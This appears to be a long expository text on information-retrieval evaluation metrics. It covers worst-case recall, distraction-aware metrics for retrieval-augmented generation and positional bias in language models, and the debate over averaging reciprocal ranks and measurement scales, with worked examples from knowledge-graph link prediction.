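### Readers who need every relevant item

Some searchers cannot stop at the first good result. Diaz and colleagues mention legal discovery, where one document in a large relevant set may be the "smoking gun", and patent searches, where a missed document may decide whether a patent is valid. People doing systematic reviews of research have similar needs. Even in an ordinary literature search, the first result may not help if the reader already knows the paper.

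To cover such cases, Diaz and colleagues treat a relevance label as a sign that an item may be useful to someone. If a query has m relevant items, a particular user could need any non-empty subset of them, which makes 2^m − 1 possible users, or 1,023 for ten items. They then ask how well a ranking serves the worst-off user.

They prove that the worst-off user is always the one who needs only the relevant item furthest down the list. For the metrics they consider, dropping the better-ranked items from a user's needs never raises that user's score, so a user who needs several items scores at least as well as one who needs only the last of them. Among users who need a single item, the one whose item is furthest down the list scores worst.

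Suppose a list has three relevant items, at ranks 1, 2 and 100, and each possible user needs a different combination of one or more of them. That gives seven users. The four who need the first item have a reciprocal rank of 1, two others have 0.5, and the user who needs only the last item has 0.01. The ordinary reciprocal rank of the list is 1, the same as the best-off users' score. If a new version of the system moves the last item from rank 100 to rank 10, the worst-off user's score rises tenfold, but the ordinary reciprocal rank stays at 1.

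Most common metrics are poor indicators of how well a ranking serves this user. Diaz and colleagues simulated 10,000 pairs of random rankings at each of several list lengths, and checked how often each metric scored the ranking that was better for the worst-off user higher. Average precision and nDCG did so in 53% to 56% of pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

In practice, comparing systems by the rank of the last relevant item often produces ties, because many systems return short lists that lack some relevant items, and Diaz and colleagues place those items at the end of the collection. Their solution, lexicographic recall, compares the last relevant items first. If these tie, it compares the second-to-last, and so on up the list. For example, if one system ranks three relevant items at 3, 40 and 900 and another ranks them at 1, 60 and 900, the last items tie. The first system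 wins because 40 is better than 60, although the second system has three times its reciprocal rank. Researchers can then count how many queries each system wins, without choosing how much to discount lower positions.

One objection to designing a metric around this reader is Cooper's argument that satisfaction depends on how many items a user wants, which may be fewer than all of them. Another is that the possible users are only combinations of items, and some may not exist. For example, hardly anyone needs only the last relevant document if it nearly duplicates the first. Diaz and colleagues acknowledge that click data and user studies cannot validate their method, because it deliberately emphasizes users who are under-represented in such data. They justify it instead with the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which judges an arrangement by how it treats the worst-off person.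 This choice is defensible for a patent office or a court, but for a shopping site it would give a lot of weight to a customer who may not exist.

Other readers work through a fixed number of results. If a laboratory can test only 50 compounds and tests them all at once, an active compound at rank 48 is worth as much as one at rank 3, and one at rank 51 is worth nothing. The share of active compounds in the top 50, unlike MRR, measures what the laboratory gets.

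### When the reader is a language model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds passages and a program puts the best few into the prompt of a large language model, which writes the answer. Like the laboratory, the model receives the whole batch. Trappolini and colleagues object to judging such a search system by MRR or nDCG for two reasons.

People read results one after another and may stop early, whereas a language model processes all the passages together. Order can still affect the model's answer, but not in the way the usual discounts imply. When Trappolini and colleagues moved a single relevant passage through a set of irrelevant ones, Qwen 2.5 7B answered more accurately with the passage at either end than in the middle. MRR and nDCG, however, fell steadily as the passage moved down.

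Their second objection is that an irrelevant passage can do harm. A person can skim it and move on, but a language model may take a wrong answer from it. Trappolini and colleagues gave six models one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones that were either weakly or strongly distracting. Accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower with the strong distractors, although all traditional metrics give both sets the same score.

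Their alternative, Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain (UDCG), begins by showing the model each passage on its own. The model must answer the question or state that the passage doesn't contain an answer. The utility of a relevant passage is the probability that the model answers. For an irrelevant passage, the same probability counts as negative, because any answer it prompts is likely to be wrong. The score for a set of passages is

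UDCG = σ(average positive utility + γ × average negative utility),

where both averages run over all the passages in the set, γ is usually 1/3, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) keeps the result between 0 and 1. The ranks of the passages do not appear in the formula. Suppose a set has one relevant passage with utility 0.9, one strong distractor at −0.9 and three weak ones at −0.1. The two averages are 0.18 and −0.24, and UDCG is 0.525. Replacing the strong distractor with a fourth weak one raises it to 0.538.

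A second version adds a separate weight for each position, which a simple linear model learns from 1,200 examples. Comparing the two versions shows how much position matters for predicting answers.

For each question, Trappolini and colleagues drew ten random sets of five passages from the 25 best results, and had a model answer from each set. They ordered the sets by outcome, with correct answers first, then abstentions, then wrong answers, and calculated how well each metric's ordering correlated with this one. They did so for six models and five collections of questions. Averaging the thirty correlations in their results gives:

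| Metric | Depends on order | Mean correlation with answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| MRR | Yes | 0.541 |
| nDCG | Yes | 0.543 |
| Hits@5 | No | 0.555 |
| Precision | No | 0.578 |
| UDCG | No | 0.640 |
| UDCG with learned position weights | Yes | 0.643 |

Leaving out the position weights costs UDCG 0.003. Plain precision, the share of relevant passages in the set, has a better correlation than MRR and nDCG in every one of the thirty combinations. (The paper puts the gain of the learned version over nDCG at 36%, or 10 points. The 10 points match its results, but on these averages they amount to an 18% gain.)

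The paper reports enough variants for Qwen 2.5 7B on the Natural Questions collection to separate the sources of the improvement. Precision has a correlation of 0.510. Replacing the yes-or-no relevance labels with utilities raises it to 0.553, and counting distractors raises it to 0.605. With learned position weights, it is 0.601.

The test favors UDCG in some respects. Half of the sets contained no relevant passage, and all traditional metrics score such sets 0, so they cannot predict whether the model will abstain or give a wrong answer. UDCG also uses the answering model's own probabilities, which are not part of relevance labels and are unavailable for some commercial models. And because the sets were drawn at random, they differed mostly in which passages they contained, so order could explain less of the difference in results. The first two problems do not affect precision's advantage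 over MRR, which is better evidence about the role of position.

*Practical RAG Evaluation* (Dallaire, 2025) proposes a metric, RA-nWG@K, that by design ignores the order of the first K passages. It grades each passage from 1 to 5, adds up the weights of the first K, and divides by the largest total that any K of the graded passages could reach. A top-grade passage always has weight 1. The next two grades have lower weights the more common they are for that query, and the two worst grades have weight 0. Suppose the 50 graded passages for a query include two of the top grade, ten of the second grade and 38 from the two worst grades. A second-grade passage then has weight 0.1. If the first ten passages in a list include one of the top grade, four of the second grade and five with weight 0, the list scores 1.4 out of a possible 2.8, or 0.5, whatever their order.

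Dallaire treats distractors separately, arguing that newer models often resist them. When Dallaire added a second ranking stage to a search system, RA-nWG@10 rose from 0.566 to 0.804, and the share of available good passages that appeared in the top ten rose from 0.592 to 0.835. These two retrieval measures agree, but Trappolini and colleagues ran a stronger test by comparing their measure with actual answers.

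### Position effects in current models

If language models reliably used some positions better than others, a metric could still have position weights, fitted to models instead of people. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found that such weights would achieve little in a working system. In their controlled tests, moving the only relevant passage changed accuracy by up to 5 points. They then arranged the top five passages from a real search system in several ways, including one that put the highest-ranked passages in the positions the model had used best in those tests. None of the arrangements differed significantly from a random shuffle.

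All four models had their worst or joint-worst accuracy when given the passages in the order the search system had ranked them, which is the order that MRR and nDCG reward. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy was 68.5% with that order, 71.0% with the passages shuffled and 71.3% with the order reversed.

Cuconasu and colleagues attribute this to the distracting passages that a good search system also finds. For more than 60% of questions, the first ten results of their stronger retrievers included at least one highly distracting passage. Relevant and distracting passages both tend to rank near the top, so a favored position helps one as much as the other.

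The position effect has also become smaller. An earlier study found that GPT-3.5 dropped by more than 20 points when the document containing the answer was in the middle. Li and colleagues gave models 20 documents and placed the one containing the answer in five different positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, or about ten of the 500 questions asked per position. The gap was larger for some models in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. Models that reason at length before answering varied less by position but used more computing time.

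The shape of the effect also varies. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites studies in which some models favored the beginning of the prompt and others the end, and in which the pattern changed with prompt length. A discount fitted to one model may therefore not suit another.

### Why the first few places still matter

Rank still matters because it determines which passages the model receives. Dallaire estimates that, at November 2025 prices, sending GPT-5 ten passages of 500 tokens (word fragments) per query cost $6.25 per 1,000 queries, and sending thirty cost $18.75, excluding the cost of the answers. Longer prompts also delay the start of the answer. Even apart from cost, Cuconasu and colleagues found little reason to send more than ten passages, since further ones were mostly irrelevant. A search system that ranks the decisive passage in the top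 ten is therefore clearly better than one that needs thirty places to include it.

Depth matters differently for search agents, language models that write their own queries, look at the results and search again. The agents in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) received the top five results of each search, for up to 100 rounds. An agent saw a document at rank 6 only if another query ranked it in the top five. The paper therefore measures the share of known relevant documents that an agent has seen by the end.

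Given the choice, agents also stop reading early. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, built an agent whose searches return up to 1,000 documents. It first sees excerpts from five, and can then page through the rest or open a document in full. They tested it with several language models on 830 difficult questions:

| Share of the needed documents | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
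|---|---|---|
| Returned by a search | 94.7% | 81.2% |
| Previewed as an excerpt | 73.6% | 43.3% |
| Opened or cited | 58.9% | 30.4% |

The agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 previewed only about half of the needed documents that its own searches returned. This looks somewhat like the behavior of an impatient human reader, so there is still some reason to give the top positions more weight.

However, an agent can make up for a poor ranking by searching again. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared search methods both on single ranked lists and as tools for an agent. The keyword method BM25 did poorly on single lists but became competitive when used by an agent, whose follow-up queries matched the documents' wording better. Good evidence in an early round shortened the search. To reward this, Zhao and colleagues multiply the quality of the final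 answer by e^(−0.05(R − 1)), where R is the number of search rounds, so each extra round lowers the score by about 5%. This is the geometric discount of RBP with p ≈ 0.95, applied to search rounds instead of ranks.

Searching again does not always help. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether agents can find papers that inspire new research. The search system's first 100 results contained 70% of the papers sought, and the agents found almost none of the remaining 30%. In that task, a paper's exact rank matters less than whether it is among the first 100.

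*Healthier LLMs* (2026), which describes a public health question-answering system, still reports MRR and nDCG for its search component, alongside Hits@K. For agents, the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) finds that researchers mainly score the final answer, though some also report cost and delay. Scoring the final answer avoids having to choose how much to discount lower ranks, but it doesn't show how often the agent searched or which searches were necessary.

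Limits on cost and context are a good reason to measure the first K places, but they give no reason to prefer rank 1 to rank 5 when the language model receives all of the top five passages. Between those ranks, reciprocal rank falls from 1 to 0.2, four-fifths of its range. If nobody knows which K a future system will use, averaging Hits@K over the likely values produces a score that favors the top. With K = 5 and K = 10 equally likely, an item scores 1 at ranks 1 to 5, 0.5 at ranks 6 to 10 and 0 after that. The average would equal MRR only if half of all systems gave their language model a single passage.

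## Averaging over queries, and whether reciprocal ranks may be averaged

A benchmark score is an average over queries, so a gain on one query can offset losses on others. The rank score function determines the size of each gain or loss. Under MRR, a query gains 0.5 when its correct item moves from rank 2 to rank 1. A move from rank 100 to rank 10 gains 0.09, so about six queries have to make that move to match the first gain. A move from rank 1,000 to rank 100 gains only 0.009, so about 56 queries have to make it.

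Other metrics trade at other rates. The table shows how many queries have to make each move to change the score as much as one query moving from rank 2 to rank 1:

| Metric | From 100 to 10 | From 1,000 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MRR | 5.6 | 56 |
| nDCG, one relevant item | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 1/r^α, α = 0.5 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| Mean rank | 0.011 | 0.0011 |

Under mean rank, one query moving from rank 100 to rank 10 counts as much as 90 queries moving from rank 2 to rank 1.

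Whether a rate is reasonable depends on the task. *Retrieving Biblical Intertextual References in Karen Blixen's Seven Gothic Tales* (2026) tests how well search methods find the Bible verses behind 189 references in Blixen's stories. One of its measures is MRR over the first ten results, where a reference scores 0 if none of the ten is correct. Suppose a new method finds verses for five references that the old one missed, each at rank 10. MRR rises by as much as if the method had moved one reference's correct verse from second place to first. A scholar tracing Blixen's sources would probably prefer the five new finds. The study also reports the share of references with a correct verse in the first ten, which rises only with the new finds.

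A plain average gives every query the same weight, so entities that appear in more queries count for more. Hoyt and colleagues point out that real knowledge graphs often contain hub entities, which occur in many facts and may therefore dominate the evaluation. A model that ranks answers well for a few hubs can make up for poor results on many rarer entities.

### Three ways to average the same ranks

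*Some Common Mistakes In IR Evaluation, And How They Can Be Avoided* (Fuhr, 2017) gives ten rules for information retrieval (IR) experiments, the first of which is "Thou shalt not compute MRR nor ERR". The argument starts with an example of two systems run on three queries, where system A ranks the first relevant document at 1, 2 and 4, and system B ranks it at 2 every time.

| | System A | System B |
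|---|---|---|
| Ranks | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Reciprocal ranks | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| MRR | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Mean rank | 2.33 | 2 |
| Median rank | 2 | 2 |

Compared with B, A is one place better on the first query and two places worse on the third. Mean rank counts this as a net loss of one place. In reciprocal ranks, A gains 0.5 on the first query and loses 0.25 on the third.

Fuhr traces the disagreement to the fact that the average of reciprocals is not generally the reciprocal of the average. System A's mean rank is 2.33, and the reciprocal of that is 0.43, well below its MRR of 0.58. For B the two are equal because its ranks don't vary. The curve 1/r flattens out as r grows, so among models with the same mean rank, MRR is lowest for the one whose ranks are all equal, and higher for one that is excellent on some queries and poor on others. Two queries at ranks 1 and 99 have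 a mean rank of 50 and an MRR of 0.505. If both are at rank 50, the mean rank is the same but MRR is 0.02.

Hoyt and colleagues place both metrics in one family, the power means. For ranks r₁ to rₙ and an exponent p, the power mean is

M(p) = ((r₁^p + … + rₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1, the power mean of the ranks is the arithmetic mean, or mean rank. With p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, whose reciprocal is MRR. Hoyt and colleagues suggest that "inverse harmonic mean rank" would be a more descriptive name for MRR. As p approaches 0, the power mean approaches the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of all n ranks. It approaches the worst rank in the set as p goes to ∞ and the best as p goes to −∞.

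*Pythagorean Mean Rank Metrics* (2021), a blog post about the same work, recommends reporting the harmonic mean rank itself, since it starts at 1 and is easy to compare with the mean rank. For system A, the harmonic mean is 1.71, the geometric mean is 2 and the arithmetic mean is 2.33. The three means always increase in this order unless all ranks are equal. For system B, all three are 2, so A leads on the harmonic mean, ties on the geometric mean and trails on the arithmetic mean.

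If we average r^p over the three queries in Fuhr's example, A's average exceeds B's by (2^p − 1)²/3, which is positive unless p is 0. A larger average is better when p is negative and worse when p is positive, so A wins for every negative p, B wins for every positive p, and they tie at p = 0. The power functions 1/r^α of Moon and colleagues correspond to p = −α, so they all favor A.

### What the mean rank gets wrong

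Mean rank has the opposite fault to MRR, because a few very bad ranks can dominate it. Suppose model C ranks the correct entity first for 99 of 100 queries and 10,000th for the last, while model D ranks it 50th every time. C's mean rank is about 101 and D's is 50, so D scores better on mean rank.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| MRR | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Geometric mean rank | 1.10 | 50 |
| Mean rank | 101 | 50 |

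By mean rank, D is twice as good as C, although it never ranks the correct entity in the top 49. C's only failure contributes 100 of the 101 points of its mean rank. That failure might be a model error or a mistake in the test data.

Hoyt and colleagues propose the geometric mean rank as the best compromise between the other two. It orders models the same way as their average log r, so halving a rank counts the same anywhere in the list. Moving from 2 to 1 counts as much as moving from 10,000 to 5,000. A tenfold improvement, such as from 100 to 10, counts as much as about 3.3 halvings. The metric still focuses on the top, because slipping one place from rank r raises log r by about 1/r. But this effect shrinks much more slowly down the list than the corresponding change in reciprocal rank, which is about 1/r².

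The geometric mean also makes relative improvements easy to interpret. Fuhr notes that the ratio of two systems' geometric means equals the geometric mean of their query-by-query ratios. If a new model lowers the geometric mean rank from 20 to 10, it has halved the ranks on average, in relative terms. Arithmetic means don't support this kind of conclusion. In another of Fuhr's examples, system A scores 0.2 and 0.5 on two queries, and system B scores 0.18 and 0.54. B has the better arithmetic mean, 0.36 against 0.35, but it is 10% worse on the first query and only 8% better on the second.

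Fuhr suggests using the data to choose between the arithmetic and geometric means. The arithmetic mean fits better if differences between systems are about the same size at low and high scores, and the geometric mean fits better if the differences grow in proportion to the scores.

The geometric mean rank still gives a lot of weight to changes that a person reading from the top would never notice, such as a drop from rank 5,000 to rank 10,000. It also has no natural value for a search that fails to return the document. Neither point is a serious problem when comparing link-prediction models that rank every entity, and the geometric mean reflects the whole list without one very bad rank dominating the result.

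### Scales of measurement

Fuhr's example shows only that two averages can disagree. The case for calling one of them a mistake rests on a theory of measurement that the psychologist S. S. Stevens set out in 1946. Stevens distinguished four types of scale by how far the numbers can change without losing what they represent:

| Scale | Permitted changes | Example | Averages it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
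| Nominal | Any relabelling | Telephone country codes | None |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Pain rated from 1 to 10 | Median |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius | Also the arithmetic mean |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length | Also the geometric and harmonic means |

In this theory, "meaningful" is a technical term for a statement that no permitted change can turn from true to false. In *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022) illustrate this with five temperatures each from Paris and Rome. The arithmetic mean is lower in Paris in both Celsius (10.4 against 11.2) and Fahrenheit (50.72 against 52.16). The geometric mean is higher in Paris in Celsius but lower in Fahrenheit, so a comparison of geometric means depends on the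 temperature scale as well as the temperatures.

Fuhr argues that reciprocal rank is only an ordinal scale. The score drops by 0.5 between rank 1 and rank 2, and by another 0.5 between rank 2 and infinity, and Fuhr doesn't accept that these steps are equal. If only the order of the scores matters, we may replace 1/r with any function that keeps the order, including −r. But using −r reverses the comparison between systems A and B, so "A has the better mean" would not be meaningful. On an ordinal scale we could use only the median, which Fuhr concedes would produce ties in most cases.

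Fuhr proposes averaging the ranks themselves, a measure called "mean first relevant", and treats it as a ratio scale of effort, on which a value of 3 means three times the effort of the ideal result. The same approach replaces expected reciprocal rank with the expected rank at which the reader stops. Suppose one list has a document at rank 1 that satisfies half of all readers, and one at rank 5 that satisfies the rest. Another list has the same documents at ranks 2 and 3. The first list has the better expected reciprocal rank, 0.6 against 0.42, but its readers go through 3 documents on average, compared with 2.5 for the second. The two measures disagree even on a single query because each also averages over readers, and they differ in how much one reader's gain offsets another's loss.

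However, averaging ranks brings back the problem that led the TREC-5 organizers to use reciprocals. A document that a system fails to return has no rank, so evaluators have to choose an arbitrary one.

### Which metrics pass the test

*Are IR Evaluation Measures on an Interval Scale?* (Ferrante, Ferro and Pontarollo, 2017) gives a formal test of whether a metric is an interval scale. It first defines which of two result lists is better, then how far apart they are, and finally checks whether the metric's scores match these distances.

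If lists are ordered only by how many relevant documents they contain, each additional relevant document is a step of the same size, and precision and recall pass the test for equal steps. Metrics that depend on rank were tested under two orderings. In the first, one relevant document counts for more than all those further down the list together. RBP with p = 0.5 passes because its weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the scores of all possible lists of a given length are evenly spaced, like binary numbers. RBP with any other p, average precision, DCG and expected reciprocal rank all fail. Under the second ordering, which favors the top less strongly, all of these metrics fail, including RBP with p = 0.5.

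The verdict on a metric therefore depends on how we first define the distance between two lists, independently of the metric. Ferrante and colleagues say people need to be able to agree on these definitions. It's hard to see why everyone should agree that one relevant document at rank 1 is worth more than nine at ranks 2 to 10, as the first ordering requires.

The test also includes an axiom called the solvability condition, which says that if one gap between two lists is larger than another, then for each end of the larger gap there must be a list inside it that is exactly the smaller gap away. Reciprocal rank fails this condition. With three results per query, the possible scores are 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. The gap from 1/2 to 1 is larger than the gap from 0 to 1/3, so some list would have to score 1/2 + 1/3, or about 0.83, and none does. When the number of possible scores is finite, the condition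 is equivalent to requiring that they be evenly spaced.

A further objection applies to metrics that divide by the number of relevant items. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr compare averaging them over queries to mixing length and mass. In average precision, if a query has one relevant item, moving it from rank 2 to rank 1 adds 0.5 to the query's score. If a query has ten, moving the first of them from rank 2 to rank 1 adds only 0.05. Both queries have equal weight in the average, so the same improvement raises the average ten times as much on one as on the other. Reciprocal rank avoids this problem because it ignores the number of relevant items.

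### Evenly spaced scores

Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021), in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, propose a way to turn any metric into an interval scale. They list every possible pattern of relevant and irrelevant results up to a fixed depth, compute the metric for each, and sort the values. Each value's position in this order becomes the new score. This preserves the user's preferences between lists and changes only the distances between their scores.

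For reciprocal rank at depth 10, the new score is 1 for first place, 0.9 for second, 0.8 for third and so on down to 0.1 for tenth, with 0 for a failure. Systems A and B then average 0.87 and 0.90, so B wins, as it does by mean rank. The average of the new scores is equivalent to mean rank on a reversed scale, with every failure counted as rank 11.

This means that the depth of the evaluation can change which system scores higher, even when the results stay the same. Suppose one system answers one query at rank 1 and fails on another, while a second system answers both at rank 5. At depth 5, the first system totals 1 and the second 0.4. At depth 10, the first still totals 1, but the second totals 1.2. Ordinary reciprocal rank gives 1 and 0.4 at both depths.

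Ferrante and colleagues tested their proposal on six kinds of metric, using existing search evaluations. They ranked systems by mean reciprocal rank and by the evenly spaced version, and Kendall's τ between the two rankings was between 0.67 and 0.93. Without ties, this means that between 3.5% and 16.5% of system pairs switched places. Across all metrics, the change altered an average of 25% of the decisions about which systems differ significantly.

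These large effects show that the spacing of scores matters in practice, but not which spacing is right. Replacing 1/r with a straight line would change many comparisons whether or not 1/r was a reasonable choice. Ferrante and colleagues say in their 2022 reply that the transformation is meant to change the outcomes, while Moffat thinks it distorts them. If the original scores reflected what users value, the new ones can hide valid conclusions, and if they didn't, spacing them evenly is unlikely to help.

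### Averaging salaries

Moffat's main counterargument is an analogy with salaries. A university has four grades of professor, paid $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The grades are ordinal, so they can't be averaged, but the university can still sensibly calculate an average salary because its pay scale assigns a number to each grade. Moffat argues that a metric does the same for result lists. The values it assigns can be averaged if there is a good reason for valuing each list that way, even though the lists themselves can't be.

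Because the four salaries are not evenly spaced, Ferrante and colleagues write that they are not an interval scale and that "means cannot be computed". In *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data*, Moffat set a quiz question asking for the average pay of two professors in the lowest grade, three in the second, one in the third and two in the highest. Moffat's answer is $812.50. Ferro replied by email that computing an average is not appropriate once we know that these four salaries are the only ones possible. As Moffat reads this position, averaging would become appropriate if the university introduced salaries of $800, $900 and $950, even if nobody received them.

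Moffat also responds to Fuhr's complaint that reciprocal rank falls as much from first place to second as from second place to nothing. If users care equally about these two differences, the scores are right to show equal steps. Tetsuya Sakai, whom Moffat quotes, had raised the same possibility in 2020. RBP with p = 0.5 also has two equal steps when there is one relevant document, since it scores 0.5 at rank 1, 0.25 at rank 2 and 0 for a failure. Yet Fuhr and Ferrante count this metric as an interval scale.

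Ferrante and colleagues answer that one should construct the scale assuming there are as many relevant documents as needed. They say that nobody makes a separate length scale for a region with short trees, or removes the marks on a ruler that no tree reaches. This is a fair reply, but the same reasoning applies to the professors, because $800 is a mark on the dollar scale whether or not anyone earns it.

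Some of Moffat's other arguments are weaker. One is that an average is like the balance point of a beam, which exists wherever the weights sit. But any set of numbers has a balance point, including telephone codes, which Moffat agrees nobody should average. Another is that effectiveness scores form a ratio scale because a useless list scores 0. A ratio scale needs a fixed zero, but having one doesn't establish that first place is worth twice as much as second.

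### What the mathematics settles

Moffat is right about the salaries, by the theory's own criterion. If average pay is higher at one university than at another, it stays higher when we convert every salary from dollars to euros. The comparison is meaningful in the technical sense because it survives every permitted transformation, whether or not the salaries are evenly spaced. *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (2025), which is about measurement in general rather than search, also defines an interval scale by the transformations it permits. Three rods of 1, 2 and 4 metres fail the solvability condition because no rod is 3 metres long, but they still have an average length.

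The condition does matter when comparisons between lists are our only evidence of their value. Suppose first place is worth 1, second place 0.5 and a failure 0, and readers tell us that going from a failure to third place is a bigger improvement than going from third to second, but a smaller one than going from second to first. Any value for third place between 0.25 and 0.5 fits these answers. At 0.3, three third places are worth 0.9, which is less than the 1 for one first place and two failures. At 0.35 they are worth 1.05, which is more. If the lists were evenly spaced in value, such comparisons would fix the values completely. With reciprocal ranks they don't, so the values have to come from another source, as salaries come from a pay table.

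The rules about scales also don't rule out MRR, even if we accept Fuhr's view that the rank of the first relevant document is a ratio scale of effort. Ferrante and colleagues list the harmonic mean among the operations permitted on a ratio scale, and MRR is the inverse of the harmonic mean rank. If we measure effort in seconds instead of documents, at ten seconds per document, every reciprocal becomes a tenth as large and system A still leads. A t-test on the reciprocals also gives the same result in either unit. Since the rules allow both the arithmetic and the harmonic mean of the ranks, they can't be used to choose between A and B.

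Suppose that typing a query and waiting for the results takes as much effort as reading three documents. The total efforts are then 4, 5 and 7 for system A, and 5 each time for B. The average reciprocal is 0.198 for A and 0.200 for B, so B now leads on the harmonic mean as well as the arithmetic mean. If the extra effort equals two documents, the systems tie on the harmonic mean, and B still leads on the arithmetic mean. So a comparison by MRR can depend on where we start counting the reader's effort, and we can't determine that starting point without knowing about readers.

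The remaining dispute is about what the score means. Moffat accepts any metric whose values researchers can defend as reflecting the benefit to users. Reporting MRR only because earlier papers did does not meet this condition. The values are also specific to a purpose. Moffat notes that a $50 raise might please a junior professor as much as a $100 raise pleases someone a grade above. Average pay would then be correct for the budget but a poor guide to how content the staff are. Similarly, an average may correctly predict what impatient searchers would pay without measuring how well a model ranks entities.

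The disagreement has affected how conferences judge papers. According to *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data*, the chairs of ECIR 2023, a European information retrieval conference, had senior reviewers check submissions against guidelines that called RR "difficult to interpret as interval scale". The chairs planned to have accepted papers corrected where this applied. Moffat objected to enforcing one side of an open debate, and that objection seems justified because the argument from even spacing is weak. Averaging reciprocal ranks remains common. The survey *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025) presents MRR as useful when the first relevant item is what matters, and the 2026 study of Blixen's stories also averages reciprocal ranks.

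In some comparisons, the scale of the scores doesn't matter. Kantor and Voorhees plotted documents found against documents read. When one system's curve is never below the other's, even a strictly ordinal reading of the scores supports the conclusion that it is the better system. The curves of systems A and B cross, because A answers more queries at rank 1 and B answers more within the first two ranks. Choosing between them requires deciding how much more an answer at rank 1 should count than one at rank 2.

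## When the choice of metric changes which model wins

Crossing curves like those of Fuhr's two systems are what allow metrics to disagree about any two models. Suppose each query has one relevant item, and let H(k) be Hits@k, the height of such a curve at rank k. With N candidates and a rank score function f, the average score is

f(N) + Σ [f(k) − f(k + 1)] × H(k), summed over k from 1 to N − 1.

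The terms in brackets are the metric's sensitivity profile, so every metric of this kind is a weighted sum of Hits@k. When two models rank the same candidates, f(N) cancels out, so the difference between their scores is the difference between their H(k) curves, weighted by the loss at each rank.

If model A's curve is never below model B's, no term in that sum is negative, so A scores at least as well as B under every metric that never gives a worse rank a better score. If the curves cross, some metrics will order the two models differently, because A has the higher Hits@K at one K and B has the higher Hits@K at another.

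Here are three invented models with 100 queries each:

| Correct items within the first | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 100 |
| Model Q | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 100 |
| Model R | 25 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |

Q has at least as many correct items as R in every column, so no metric can prefer R. P's curve crosses both of the others. If all items are exactly at the ranks shown in the header, the scores are:

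| | MRR | Average of 1/√r | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.478 | 0.568 | 33.1 |
| Model Q | 0.451 | 0.586 | 15.7 |
| Model R | 0.377 | 0.510 | 25.6 |

P's ten extra first places add 0.05 to its MRR relative to Q, and its deficit further down subtracts only 0.023, so P wins. Under 1/√r, the same first places add 0.029 and the deficit subtracts 0.047, so Q wins. P still beats R under 1/√r, and only mean rank reverses that pair. When two models' curves cross, metrics can therefore disagree about which model is better, but any two particular metrics may still agree.

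In the family 1/r^α, lowering α shifts weight away from the top ranks. If two models' curves cross only once, lowering α can therefore change the winner at most once, and any change favors the model that is behind at the top.

### Six models on six knowledge graphs

Moon and colleagues tested how often this happens with real models. Their framework, PROBE, uses the version of 1/r^α stretched to run from 0 to 1. For rank r among N candidates, the score is

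(r^(−α) − N^(−α)) / (1 − N^(−α)).

With α = 1 the formula gives a rescaled reciprocal rank, and with α = −1 it equals AUC for a single relevant item. It is undefined at α = 0, but as α approaches 0 it approaches 1 − ln r/ln N, which orders models the same way as the geometric mean rank if N is the same for all queries. The five values of α in the experiment cover the range from MRR to the mean rank, with the geometric mean rank in between.

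They trained four models that represent entities and relations as vectors or similar numerical objects (RotatE, ComplEx, HousE and TuckER) and two that learn logical rules (pLogicNet and RNNLogic). On WN18RR, a graph of 40,943 entities, the models placed as follows:

| | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0 | α = −0.5 | α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pLogicNet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| RNNLogic | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
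| ComplEx | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| RotatE | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TuckER | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| HousE | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

HousE rises from last place to first, and RNNLogic drops from second place to last. TuckER is first at all five values on FB15k-237, a reduced version of FB15k, and on UMLS, a small medical graph. The winner changes on the other four graphs.

A breakdown of ranks on WN18RR shows where the curves of HousE and RNNLogic cross. RNNLogic has 423 more correct entities in the first two places, and HousE has 833 more at ranks 3 to 100. Adding these up from the top gives:

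| Within the first | Model with more correct entities | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | RNNLogic | 423 |
| 10 | HousE | 45 |
| 20 | HousE | 170 |
| 50 | HousE | 331 |
| 100 | HousE | 410 |

The running total matters here because a model with fewer first places has more items left to fill the ranks below, so having more items at ranks 3 to 100 does not by itself make a model better at any cut-off.

The crossing near rank 10 explains why HousE overtakes RNNLogic as α falls, but it explains almost none of the gap at α = −1. The scores there correspond to mean ranks of about 2,680 for HousE and 6,550 for RNNLogic, a difference of 3,870. The first hundred ranks can account for at most about 100 of those places. The rest comes from entities too far down the list for a reader to find. One possible cause is that a rule-based model gives the same score to every entity its rules don't reach. Moon and colleagues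 assign tied entities their average rank, so a correct entity tied with nearly all the others would land near rank 20,000. If that happened on a third of the queries, it would be enough to produce RNNLogic's mean rank.

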